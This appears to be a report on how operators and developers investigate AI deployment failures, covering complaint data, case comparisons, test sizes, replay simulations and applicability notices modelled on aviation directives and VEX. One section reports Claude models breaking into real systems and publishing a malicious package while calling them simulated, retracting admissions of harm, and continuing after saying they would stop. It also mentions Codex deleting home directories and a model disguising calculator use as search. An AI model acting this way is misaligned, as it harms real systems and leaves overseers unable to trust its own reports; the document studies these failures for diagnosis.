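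Following up a random sample of the incomplete reports can recover some of the missing details. NHTSA did something similar for complaints its keyword search might have missed. A broader search, mostly of Camry complaints, turned up 381 more, of which 146 alleged unintended acceleration. The mix of incidents in those 146 closely resembled the mix NHTSA already had, so leaving them out made almost no difference.

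### A model's account of itself

When an agent deletes the wrong file, the user often asks it why and pastes the answer into the report. Research on the Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests gives good reasons to treat such answers with caution, even though they read like first-hand accounts.

During its incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic showed the output of each tool the model had used, without the history, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only three steps, or about 1%. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of steps and didn't address whether it was real in 27%.

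The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the output was real, and nobody had asked the original. But excluding the steps where the original did not address the question raises its figure to only about 1.5%. The internal research model showed a smaller gap while it was testing whether its internet was real. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy judged 66% to be real.

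Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The answer depended heavily on when and how the researchers asked:

- **Timing.** Soon after the model had settled on its plan to publish a malicious package, it admitted possible effects in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the share was close to zero. It rose again to about 40% after the harness had shortened the conversation for the second time.
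- **Audience.** The model admitted possible harm in 13% of answers under normal conditions and in 27% when the question said that the reply was a private note. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect.
- **Follow-up.** When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. It stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

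Other models changed their answers just as easily under questioning. Opus 4.7 first answered in 75% of samples that it had permission to access the real company's system. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company, it conceded every time that it did not. Operators would therefore have reported that the agent believed it was authorised if they asked only the first question, but that it knew it was not if they asked both. The second question was leading, so the concession is not a reliable account of the model's earlier reasoning either.

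A model's statements about what it would do are no more reliable. In 225 of 300 samples, the internal research model answered that it would not proceed if its target were real. In 210 of those, it continued the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

In July 2026, Anthropic relied on the models' written reasoning to say that they appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis alone. Its later assessment added the resampling experiments and tools that try to interpret the model's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, one of these tools produced text suggesting the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the tool can make things up.

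Anthropic says that in practice it still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than newer methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. An operator that rents a model has even less choice, but it can keep the full record of the session, show the important tool outputs to a new copy of the model, and ask the same question in several neutral ways. If the answers disagree, the record is more useful to the developer than any of them. The model's explanation belongs in the report with the model's other output, not in the field for the cause.

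### When the complaints were right

Despite these errors, user complaints have revealed real faults that developers' tests had missed. Anthropic's routine evaluations failed to catch the three serving bugs of 2025, and its code reviews and automated tests failed to catch the idle-session bug of 2026. In both years, users noticed a change before Anthropic could explain it.

Operators were much better at describing what had gone wrong and when than at explaining why. Many thought the model itself had become less intelligent, when the faults were in the serving software or the harness. Their accounts also contradicted one another, partly because of sticky routing. An investigator who demanded a consistent story or a correct diagnosis would have dismissed their reports.

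Some of the Toyota complaints also described real defects. Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal itself could stick. Among 831 Camry complaints, NHTSA found two, and possibly four, from drivers whose pedal sensors had developed a tiny electrical short. This fault was minor and had caused none of the dramatic incidents in the news, but all four drivers described its unusual effect exactly. The pedal did nothing at first, and then the car jerked forward.

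NHTSA calls complaints a valuable way to screen for defects, even after a burst of publicity, because individual reports can describe the circumstances in useful detail. A developer can use operator reports the same way. Even three detailed reports from unconnected operators justify an investigation if they agree on the symptom and the date it started, especially if they arrived before anyone had publicised the problem. A thousand reports that the model "feels worse" after a popular post may also justify one, but they are very weak evidence of how many deployments are affected.

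## Confirming the condition with logs and tests

Reports can justify an investigation, but they can't show that a suspected condition causes the failure. To check whether it does, investigators compare sessions that failed with sessions that worked, and run tests in which they control the condition. OpenAI did both in October 2025, after users complained that its coding agent Codex had got worse.

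### The Codex investigation

The complaints increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched the model GPT-5-Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report from the Codex team, says that neither OpenAI's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics showed an obvious problem. OpenAI still had a group of engineers spend a week thinking of possible causes and checking them one by one.

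It also made three changes that simplified the search:

1. It improved Codex's feedback command, so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. They began sorting through more than 100 reports a day.
2. It moved all employees to the setup that outside customers used.
3. It removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on or off for some users, and started removing 80 more.

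Feature flags make a fault hard to isolate because two customers on the same version can be running different code. Sixty independent on/off flags allow more than a billion billion combinations.

The engineers then trained models to predict whether users kept using Codex from one hour to the next. The inputs included the model, the version of Codex, the operating system, the time of day, the server cluster, the hardware and the customer's subscription plan. If users served by one type of hardware leave sooner, that hardware may be producing worse answers. The engineers also evaluated the production systems on each type of hardware and every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards.

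| Suspect | What OpenAI checked | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Evaluations by hardware type, and the models of user retention | Slightly worse performance; OpenAI stopped using it |
| Repeated summaries of a conversation | User feedback and evaluations | Performance fell as the number of summaries in a session rose |
| Constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model can choose | Reports of answers that changed language mid-sentence | A bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions |
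| File editing | User reports | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted a file and recreated it, which was risky if something interrupted it |
| Slow responses | Response times and user reports | No general slowdown, but the model sometimes retried tasks with longer and longer time limits |
| Web search, prompt changes and Codex versions | Evaluations | No contribution to a decline |
| Format of requests to the model | More than 100 code changes, and the tokens sent by versions spanning several months | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on performance |

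OpenAI concluded that several small problems had combined with gradual changes in behaviour, and it found no single large cause. One such change was that a growing share of sessions used summaries, so more users would have encountered that condition even if the software had stayed the same. Tibo does not explain why summaries became more common while the numbers of turns and tokens per session held fairly steady.

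The sampling bug was too rare to affect OpenAI's metrics much, but someone with 20 sessions a week would have up to a 5% chance of encountering it each week, so it could still produce many complaints.

The investigation's findings also left out at least one fault. On 1 October, OpenAI had released a version of Codex with a security measure that deleted certain environment variables, settings that programs use to find other software. This presumably made no difference on most machines. On some, programs that Codex started could no longer find fast mathematical libraries and used slow ones without warning. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch timed one calculation at 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it.

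The user reported the fault in January 2026 with a test OpenAI could repeat, and OpenAI merged a repair the next day. OpenAI's *fix*, the note that accompanied the repair, confirms that missing variables can cause significant performance problems. OpenAI's October evaluations had covered versions with this fault, but a test machine without the unusual library setup would have run those versions normally.

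### Comparing sessions that failed with sessions that worked

An operator can start with a simpler comparison than OpenAI's retention models. In a hypothetical example, an operator suspects that web search makes its agent fail. It collects 200 failed sessions and 200 randomly chosen successful ones from the same weeks, then checks whether search was on in each.

| | Search on | Search off |
|---|---|---|
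| Failed | 130 | 70 |
| Worked | 70 | 130 |

The odds that search was on are 130 to 70 (1.86) for failed sessions and 70 to 130 (0.54) for sessions that worked. Dividing 1.86 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. If search were unrelated to failure, the ratio would be close to 1. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.3 to 5.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

In the table, 130 of the 200 sessions with search on failed, but this proportion is not a failure rate because the operator chose to collect as many failures as successes. The odds ratio does not depend on that choice. When failures are rare, it is also close to the ratio of the two failure rates, so sessions with search appear to fail about 3.4 times as often as sessions without it.

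The sessions that worked need to come from the same users and products as the failures. Codex's feedback command lets users mark a good result, but the users who do so may differ from everyone else. Drawing sessions at random from the logs avoids this problem. A few unnoticed failures in the sample would make little difference as long as failures are rare.

### Confounding

The association with web search could still be misleading. If people use search mostly in long sessions, and long sessions fail for another reason, search will look guilty because of the sessions in which it appears. Session length is then a confounder, something associated with both the suspected condition and the failure. The operator can check for this by stratifying, which means making a separate comparison for each group of similar sessions. Here are the same 400 sessions divided by length:

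| | Long, search on | Long, search off | Short, search on | Short, search off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 120 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Worked | 30 | 10 | 40 | 120 |

The odds ratio for search is now exactly 1 in both groups. Search was on in three quarters of both the failures and the successes among long sessions, and in one quarter of each among short sessions. The odds ratio for length is 16 whether search was on or off, so length is a much better candidate. In real data, the odds ratios would differ somewhat between groups, and the operator could combine them with a weighted average such as the Mantel-Haenszel estimate.

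Stratifying can also hide a real cause. Suppose search causes failures by filling the context with results and making sessions longer. Comparing only sessions of equal length would then remove that effect. The table looks the same whether or not search lengthens sessions, so the operator has to know how the system works or run an experiment to tell.

Time is another common confounder. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tracked rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT through several model releases. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was deployed than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Comparing the week before a change with the week after can therefore be misleading.

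A gradual release gives a better comparison. If a developer randomly chooses which users get a change first, it can compare them with everyone else on the same days. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic said it would gradually release changes that might affect the model's intelligence, as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports.

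Testing many conditions at once raises the risk of a false positive. If an investigator checks 20 irrelevant conditions separately at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look important. A condition found this way needs confirmation from new data. OpenAI's evaluations found slightly worse performance on its older hardware, and the retention models gave that finding some support.

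### Changing one condition at a time

An experiment avoids most confounding because the investigator decides which runs have the suspected condition. The operator in the example can run the same tasks with search on and off, keeping the model, prompt, harness and other settings fixed. The failure rate will rise with search on if search makes sessions longer and the longer sessions fail, but not if search merely tends to be used in sessions that are already long. The resampling experiments on Claude's security incidents used the same approach, with edits to the evidence or instructions in a transcript.

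Tests can usefully vary both the model and the software around it. Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and found that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

Changing one condition at a time can miss a failure that requires two. In July 2026, Codex deleted some users' home directories, the folders that hold their documents and downloads. To create a temporary folder, it had tried to change the setting that gives the home directory's location, and then it deleted the real home directory. 24tv.ua's *Будьте обрежені* reports that this happened when users had given Codex full access to the system and turned off automatic review. If both conditions are necessary, an engineer who starts from a safe setup and changes only one setting will never see the failure.

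The engineer can solve this problem by starting from the setup that failed and restoring one setting at a time. The failure should stop when either of the two necessary conditions is removed. Testing every combination would also work, but ten on-off conditions have 1,024 combinations. Because this failure is so destructive, the tests also need an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it.

If removing a condition stops the failure, restoring it should bring the failure back. This check guards against the possibility that something else changed at the same time. After the repair, the failure rate should return to its earlier level in real use as well.

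OpenAI has automated much of this process for slowdowns in its services. *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* describes agents that find when a slowdown began, identify the affected requests, and check whether a deployment or configuration change could explain the slowdown. Another agent checks the result after the repair. In just over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600. Slowdowns are easier to investigate than wrong answers because a computer can measure response time without judging quality.

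### How many runs a test needs

Small differences in failure rates require surprisingly large tests. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a condition raises the failure rate from 2% to 3%. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the approximate number of runs needed under each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 2% and 3%, the expression in square brackets is 0.0487 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is about 3,800. The operator needs about 7,600 runs in total.

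| Failure rate without the condition | Failure rate with it | Runs needed under each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 140 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 39,000 |

With only 100 runs in each group, the operator should expect two failures without the condition and three with it. There is about a 40% chance that the runs with the condition would produce no more failures than the runs without it.

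Running the same tasks under both conditions can reduce the number of tasks needed, and Jarmak recommends comparing outcomes item by item. Suppose 40 of 2,000 tasks fail on new hardware and 60 of 2,000 fail on old hardware. If these were two separate sets of tasks, the difference would be barely significant (p ≈ 0.04). If the tasks were the same and 36 failed on both, then 24 would have failed only on the old hardware and 4 only on the new. A split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in 10,000 tests if hardware made no difference.

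Pairing helps because difficult tasks that fail under both conditions provide no evidence about the hardware, so they drop out of the comparison. If failures occur at random across tasks, few tasks will fail twice and pairing will help very little.

The operator should also decide before the test starts when to stop it. If the operator checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Some statistical methods allow continuous checking, including one that Li and colleagues apply to unseen failures. They also show how an inexpensive automated grader can replace some of the more reliable labels without invalidating their bound.

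A test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. If 6 of 300 runs fail with web search on and 6 of 300 fail with it off, the estimated effect is zero. But the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 percentage points in either direction, so search might still double the failure rate. Tibo doesn't give the size of the Codex evaluations or their margins of error, so readers can't tell how large an effect of web search or prompt changes OpenAI could rule out.

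### When engineers cannot reproduce the failure

An engineer often cannot make a reported failure happen again, because the attempt differs from the customer's session in some way.

The most basic difference is the software itself. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the idle-session bug partly because of its internal versions. In Codex, the security measure that deleted environment variables ran only in release builds, the versions that OpenAI ships to users. Bolin's *fix*, a note on a code change from December 2025, describes a crash that the same measure caused when a variable's name contained a character such as "Ö". Bolin could reproduce the crash in a release build but not in a development build, which helped locate the fault.

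Using the public version is not always enough to reproduce a failure. OpenAI had already moved its staff to the customers' setup in October, but that change would not have given their computers the library layouts that exposed the slowdown. The best place to reproduce such a failure is the customer's machine. If that is impossible, the customer can send a list of its settings and software versions. johnzfitch found a very simple check for this failure, which was to print the variables inside a Codex session and compare them with those outside it.

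Reproducing an intermittent fault takes many attempts. The engineer can save the exact request and replay it several hundred times, or make the suspected condition more extreme, for example by increasing the load. Extra logging can affect the fault, as with the compiler bug at Anthropic, which changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

Software sometimes changes before anyone investigates a failure. Keeping old versions available lets investigators test them side by side, as OpenAI did with Codex. Public status pages can't replace these tests. OpenAI's *Codex Github Issues* (2026), a notice about a short disruption, states that the status page's availability figures are aggregated across all tiers, models and error types. A failure that affects one model on one plan might not show up in those figures.

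Privacy rules can also prevent engineers from reading the conversation that failed, but a case comparison needs only a record of whether each session failed and which conditions applied. A developer can keep each session's version, hardware, context size, longest pause and number of summaries without its text, and look them up when an operator reports a failure.

Some failures have no label because nobody reported them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to search users' responses to the AI for signs of failure. A complaint or correction may reveal a mistake that would be hard to recognise from the answer alone. Like operator reports, this method depends on users noticing the mistake.

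### Replaying real conversations

Tests on specially written tasks can miss a failure because the tasks don't contain its trigger. OpenAI tries to avoid this by replaying real conversations with a new model before releasing it. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure, which they call deployment simulation:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
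2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers calculate how often each occurs.
5. After the release, they apply the same checks to real conversations and compare the rates.

Simulating deployment before release can estimate whether a new model still has a known failure and how often users will encounter it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

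The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes, those in which the real rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past, cover only prohibited content. For large changes in that category, the older tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation.

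But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's average score was no better than that of assuming the rates would stay the same, though the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Many of the rates had hardly changed since the previous model. Among the 11 that had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error for 8. OpenAI finalised these forecasts before looking at the real rates, but it had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and later corrected errors in the comparison figures.

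The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues changed one part of the simulation at a time:

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What differed |
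|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own users' conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | The model and the mix of conversations | The simulated environment |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own users' conversations, and on those of GPT-5.2's users | The model and the simulated environment | The mix of conversations |

Most of the largest errors came from an imperfect copy of the environment. With a perfect copy, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they sampled replies through different software from the software that served real users, which they have since corrected. If the trigger for a failure is in a tool or the serving system, a replay can therefore miss it even with exactly the right conversation.

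Replays can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and found none. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that this search would find any new kind that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. The calculation assumes that there are no more than ten new kinds and that the search never misses one that appears ten times.

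The ChatGPT sample excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, everyone who used the API, and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about the invented law firm, which uploads long contracts. An operator like this can replay its own past conversations on a new model or with a changed setting, if it has kept them and has permission to use them.

### Agents and public data

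Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent changes files and contacts other systems. Letting an untested model repeat these actions on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees and had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

The invented responses were unconvincing at first. A third model trying to tell a simulated session from a real one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code from that time, examples of real tool responses, and read-only access to network services, and the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The original session helps because it shows which tools failed or timed out, and Williams and colleagues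 note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. It helps less when the new model approaches the task very differently.

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the errors were about 37 times larger for failures associated with agents than for other kinds. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they would rarely expose a failure that needs a long session, several summaries or a broken tool.

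## Telling operators whether they are affected

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot air defence battery that should have intercepted it did not fire, because a software fault made its radar look in the wrong place. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (GAO, 1992), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, the US Army had released corrected software nine days earlier and warned Patriot users of the fault four days earlier. But the software had not yet reached Dhahran, and users could not tell from the warning whether it applied to them.

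### The clock error at Dhahran

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from when it started up. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert this count into seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, and the computer had room for only 24 bits. GAO's figures imply that it lost about 0.0000000954 seconds on every tenth, which is the error that results from cutting off the binary form of 0.1 after 23 places. An hour contains 36,000 tenths, so after 100 hours the error was

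100 × 36,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The radar looked for the missile only inside a predicted area, and the clock error moved that area away from the target.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift in metres | Shift as a share of the search area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

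The Patriot lost a target once its range gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

Two of GAO's figures do not quite fit the rest. GAO lists the computer's time at 100 hours as 359,999.6667 seconds, an error of 0.3333 seconds, but the drift rate gives 0.3433. The distances also imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second, while the text gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be 575 metres. Neither discrepancy affects the 20-hour limit, which is based on a shift that Israeli forces had measured.

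Engineers had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf War batteries stayed in fixed positions. American commanders decided not to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the US Army's Patriot Project Office received their data, which showed the 20% shift after 8 hours. Officials thought the Israelis' long running times were unusual. They corrected the software by 16 February but did not work out how long a Patriot could run without the correction.

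On 21 February, the office told users that "very long run times" could shift the search area and that new software was coming. It didn't say how many hours counted as very long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The battery at Dhahran had been running since at least that day. The corrected software arrived there on 26 February, the day after the attack.

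The missing number was easy to calculate, since a shift of 20% in 8 hours is 2.5% an hour, which reaches 50% after 20 hours. Users could have followed an instruction to reboot every 8 hours without understanding binary fractions. Each reboot set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so a battery would have been out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day.

### Airworthiness directives

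The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was much more precise about a similar fault in a 2015 directive on the Boeing 787. A software counter in the units that control the aircraft's generators overflowed after 248 days of continuous power (Federal Register, 2015). (The limit probably arises because a counter of hundredths of a second reaches 2³¹ after 248.6 days.) If the four main units had started at the same time, they would all stop supplying power together, even in flight. Boeing had found the problem in a laboratory.

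| What an operator needs to know | Patriot message, 1991 | Boeing 787 directive, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Which equipment has the fault? | Patriot systems | All Boeing 787s |
| What triggers it? | "Very long run times" | 248 days of continuous power |
| What should the operator do? | Expect new software | Switch off the electrical power |
| By when? | Not stated | At least every 120 days, with 7 days' grace for aircraft already past that limit |

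The 120-day interval leaves enough margin that an airline could miss one power-down, do the next one on day 240, and still avoid the overflow.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) allows the FAA to issue an airworthiness directive, which is legally enforceable, when a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive applies to every product it identifies, even if the owner has modified the affected part. An owner who believes the modification removed the danger has to show this to the FAA. An AI operator that has rewritten part of its harness might likewise assume too quickly that a notice no longer applies to it.

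Each directive has an applicability paragraph, which lists the affected models and, where useful, their serial numbers. AviationPros' *The Anatomy of an AD* says that different people write these paragraphs inconsistently, which can confuse readers, but gives a good example from a directive for the Learjet Model 60, which covers "serial numbers 60-001 through 60-145 inclusive". An owner can tell whether the directive applies by reading the plate on the aircraft.

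The FAA's draft manual for writers of directives explains how to choose the other numbers. If aircraft show cracks at 10,000 landings, an engineer may require the first inspection before 5,000. Some aircraft will already have passed that point, so the writer adds a grace period to avoid grounding them unnecessarily. Deadlines normally use flight hours or landings, since wear depends on use, but calendar time is better for corrosion, which continues while an aircraft is parked. An AI developer similarly has to choose between counting tokens, turns and idle hours.

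A more recent case shows how a notice can cover a whole fleet without requiring everyone to act. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls of its A320 family need. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day, after one aircraft had briefly pitched down by itself. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) covers all serial numbers of the listed models, but divides the aircraft into two groups:

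- **Group 1** had version L104 of a flight control computer, in a configuration that Airbus had specified. Airlines had to replace or modify the computer before the next flight, apart from up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.
- **Group 2** was every other aircraft. Airlines could keep flying them but could not modify them in a way that would put them in Group 1.

The Group 2 rule guards against the kind of change that could expose the parcel company in the invented case. The directive does not mention solar radiation. Airlines cannot control the sun, so they only had to check for the fault.

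According to AeroMorning, Airbus also told airlines that the same hardware with earlier software was safe, as was a newer type of computer. The definitions still had to be revised. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, identifies the affected computer by two part numbers instead of its name alone, and accepts more types of replacement.

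### Status labels for software

Software companies have a voluntary format for this purpose, called the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). It lets a supplier or anyone else publish, in a form that programs can read, whether a security vulnerability affects a product. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency, defines four statuses:

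- **Not affected:** users need to do nothing. The author has to explain why.
- **Affected:** the author has to include a statement that should describe what users can do about it.
- **Fixed:** the listed versions contain a repair.
- **Under investigation:** nobody has reached a final answer, and the author expects to change the status.

Each statement in a VEX document gives one status for one vulnerability in one or more products, with a version number and dates that show when the statement changed. If a product is missing from the document, readers must not assume any status for it. This rule avoids the mistake of the Patriot officials, who assumed that users they had not heard from were unaffected.

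A component can be affected while the product that contains it is not. A developer could therefore mark a model as affected, and an operator could publish a separate statement that its product is not affected. The operator would have to support that statement with one of five standard reasons or write its own. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) explains the five standard reasons. The AI examples below are invented.

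| Accepted reason for "not affected" | Meaning | A parallel in an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product does not include the faulty component | The operator wrote its own harness and does not use the faulty one |
| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there, but without the faulty code | The operator runs an older version from before the fault |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product never runs the faulty code | The fault is in reading images, and the product accepts only text |
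| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by an adversary | An attacker cannot make the code do harm | An assistant that can be tricked by malicious emails has no access to email |
| Inline mitigations already exist | A built-in protection blocks the harm, and users cannot turn it off | The harness ends every conversation at 50,000 tokens |

The third reason applies in many real cases. For example, programs that used the encryption library OpenSSL only to generate random numbers were safe from Heartbleed, a serious vulnerability in another part of the library.

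None of the five currently fits the parcel company, because nothing prevents a long conversation. The company could describe this in free text, but it would have a much better reason to call itself unaffected if its harness had a hard limit on conversation length.

VEX has other gaps when a failure is not a security problem. Two of the five reasons concern attackers, but in the invented case a long contract is enough to trigger the memory fault. The required fields also don't include a failure rate. A deployment that fails ten times a day and one that fails once a year would both be "affected", although their operators would probably make different decisions.

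Adoption of VEX has been slow even for ordinary software. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) describes publication as a business decision for most suppliers. OpenSSF's *Signal in the Noise* (2026), which collects the experience of companies including Google, Microsoft and Cisco, calls adoption "inconsistent and uncertain".

### What AI developers publish

AI developers have no common format for applicability, so the level of detail varies widely. The table compares several notices discussed in earlier sections.

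| Notice | Model and product | Platform | Dates | Settings and use | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on its serving bugs, September 2025 | Both | Cloud service and type of chip | Yes | Certain batch sizes, without numbers | Yes, for misrouting |
| Anthropic on Claude Code, April 2026 | Both | Not relevant to faults in the harness | Yes | Effort setting, and more than an hour idle | No figure |
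| OpenAI on Codex, October 2025 | Both | Older hardware | When complaints increased | Repeated summaries, without a limit | Yes, for one bug |
| OpenAI on ChatGPT's safeguards, August 2025 | Product | No | No | Long conversations, without a number | No |

Anthropic's two reports come closest to an airworthiness directive. The 2025 report showed customers who bought Claude through Vertex AI that misrouting had barely affected that service, and programmers could learn from the 2026 report that an hour's break triggered the fault. But Anthropic published both reports after fixing the faults, so they mainly helped customers decide which past work to check.

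OpenAI's warning about long conversations has the same weakness as the Patriot message. An operator that builds a companion app cannot tell from it whether 30 or 300 messages are too many. OpenAI may not have had a single number to give, since safeguards can weaken gradually. It could still have published failure rates at several conversation lengths so that each operator could choose a limit.

Status pages are quicker, but OpenAI's is too general to rule out a fault in one model. System cards, which developers publish with new models, can describe a model's behaviour in detail. However, a card written at release cannot include the dates of a serving fault that appears two months later or the share of requests it affects.

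Several proposals would make such information more consistent. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) want to adapt the disclosure process for security vulnerabilities so that it covers flaws in machine learning, with an adjudicator to decide which reports are valid. They point out that the usual definition of a vulnerability would exclude many important reports of bias. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a standard record with the model's type and version, the root cause, the affected products and the conditions for exploiting the flaw.

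A newer proposal, AIVEX, would extend one of the VEX formats to AI. According to SecurityWeek, it adds fields for the model's origin, its exposure to attack while running, the kind of safety at stake and the stage of the AI's life cycle. Software could use these to recommend that an operator repair a flaw now, defer it or monitor it. Security staff would still have to judge by hand how much a flaw matters in their own deployment. None of the four fields covers session length, settings or serving platform, so AIVEX would need more fields to describe most of the triggers in the table above.

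NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and publishes models, doubts that it would help users to list individual models in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It argues that a model should get an entry only if it has failed in a way that violates a security property and the problem is specific to that model. In its view, almost no reported weakness meets both conditions, because any model is open to certain kinds of attack.

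This is a reasonable objection to listing every model as vulnerable to malicious prompts. It is less relevant to the faults in Anthropic's reports, which affected particular versions and had start and end dates. Those faults would fail NVIDIA's first test, because forgetting why it edited a file does not make a coding agent insecure. A catalogue limited to security would therefore leave them out, even though a notice could have helped customers.

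### A notice for the invented memory fault

An applicability statement for the memory fault could fit on one page. All the details here are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Affected; repair expected by 20 June |
| Failure | The model loses the operator's opening instructions |
| Versions and services | Version 3.2, through the developer's own API only |
| Dates | Since 2 June |
| Trigger | Conversations longer than 90,000 tokens |
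| Failure rate | About 1 in 100 such conversations, and 1 in 10 when servers are busy |
| Not affected | Deployments that enforce a limit below 90,000 tokens |
| What to do now | Split long files, or repeat the instructions after 80,000 tokens |
| Past work | Check answers from long conversations since 2 June |
| How to test | Send the attached conversation 300 times and look for the missing instruction |
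| Next update | 12 June, or earlier if the trigger changes |

The published threshold is lower than the 100,000 tokens at which the fault begins, for the same reason that the FAA chose 120 days rather than 248. The law firm can look up how long its conversations are, apply the failure rates, and see that it should expect about 1.2 failures a day. The developer needs to test the workaround before recommending it, because repeated instructions might also disappear.

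If the fault depended on batch size, which operators cannot see, the developer would have to identify the affected requests from its own logs and send each operator a list. A developer that serves the model can sometimes remove the need for a decision, as Microsoft did when it capped the length of Bing's conversations.

### Deciding before the answer is known

Operators often have to act while a fault is still under investigation. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it should prevent:

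C < q × N × H × r

C is the cost of the precaution, and q is the probability that the deployment is affected. N is the expected number of failures during the investigation if the deployment is affected, calculated with the exposure formula. H is the average harm from one failure, and r is the share of that harm the precaution would prevent.

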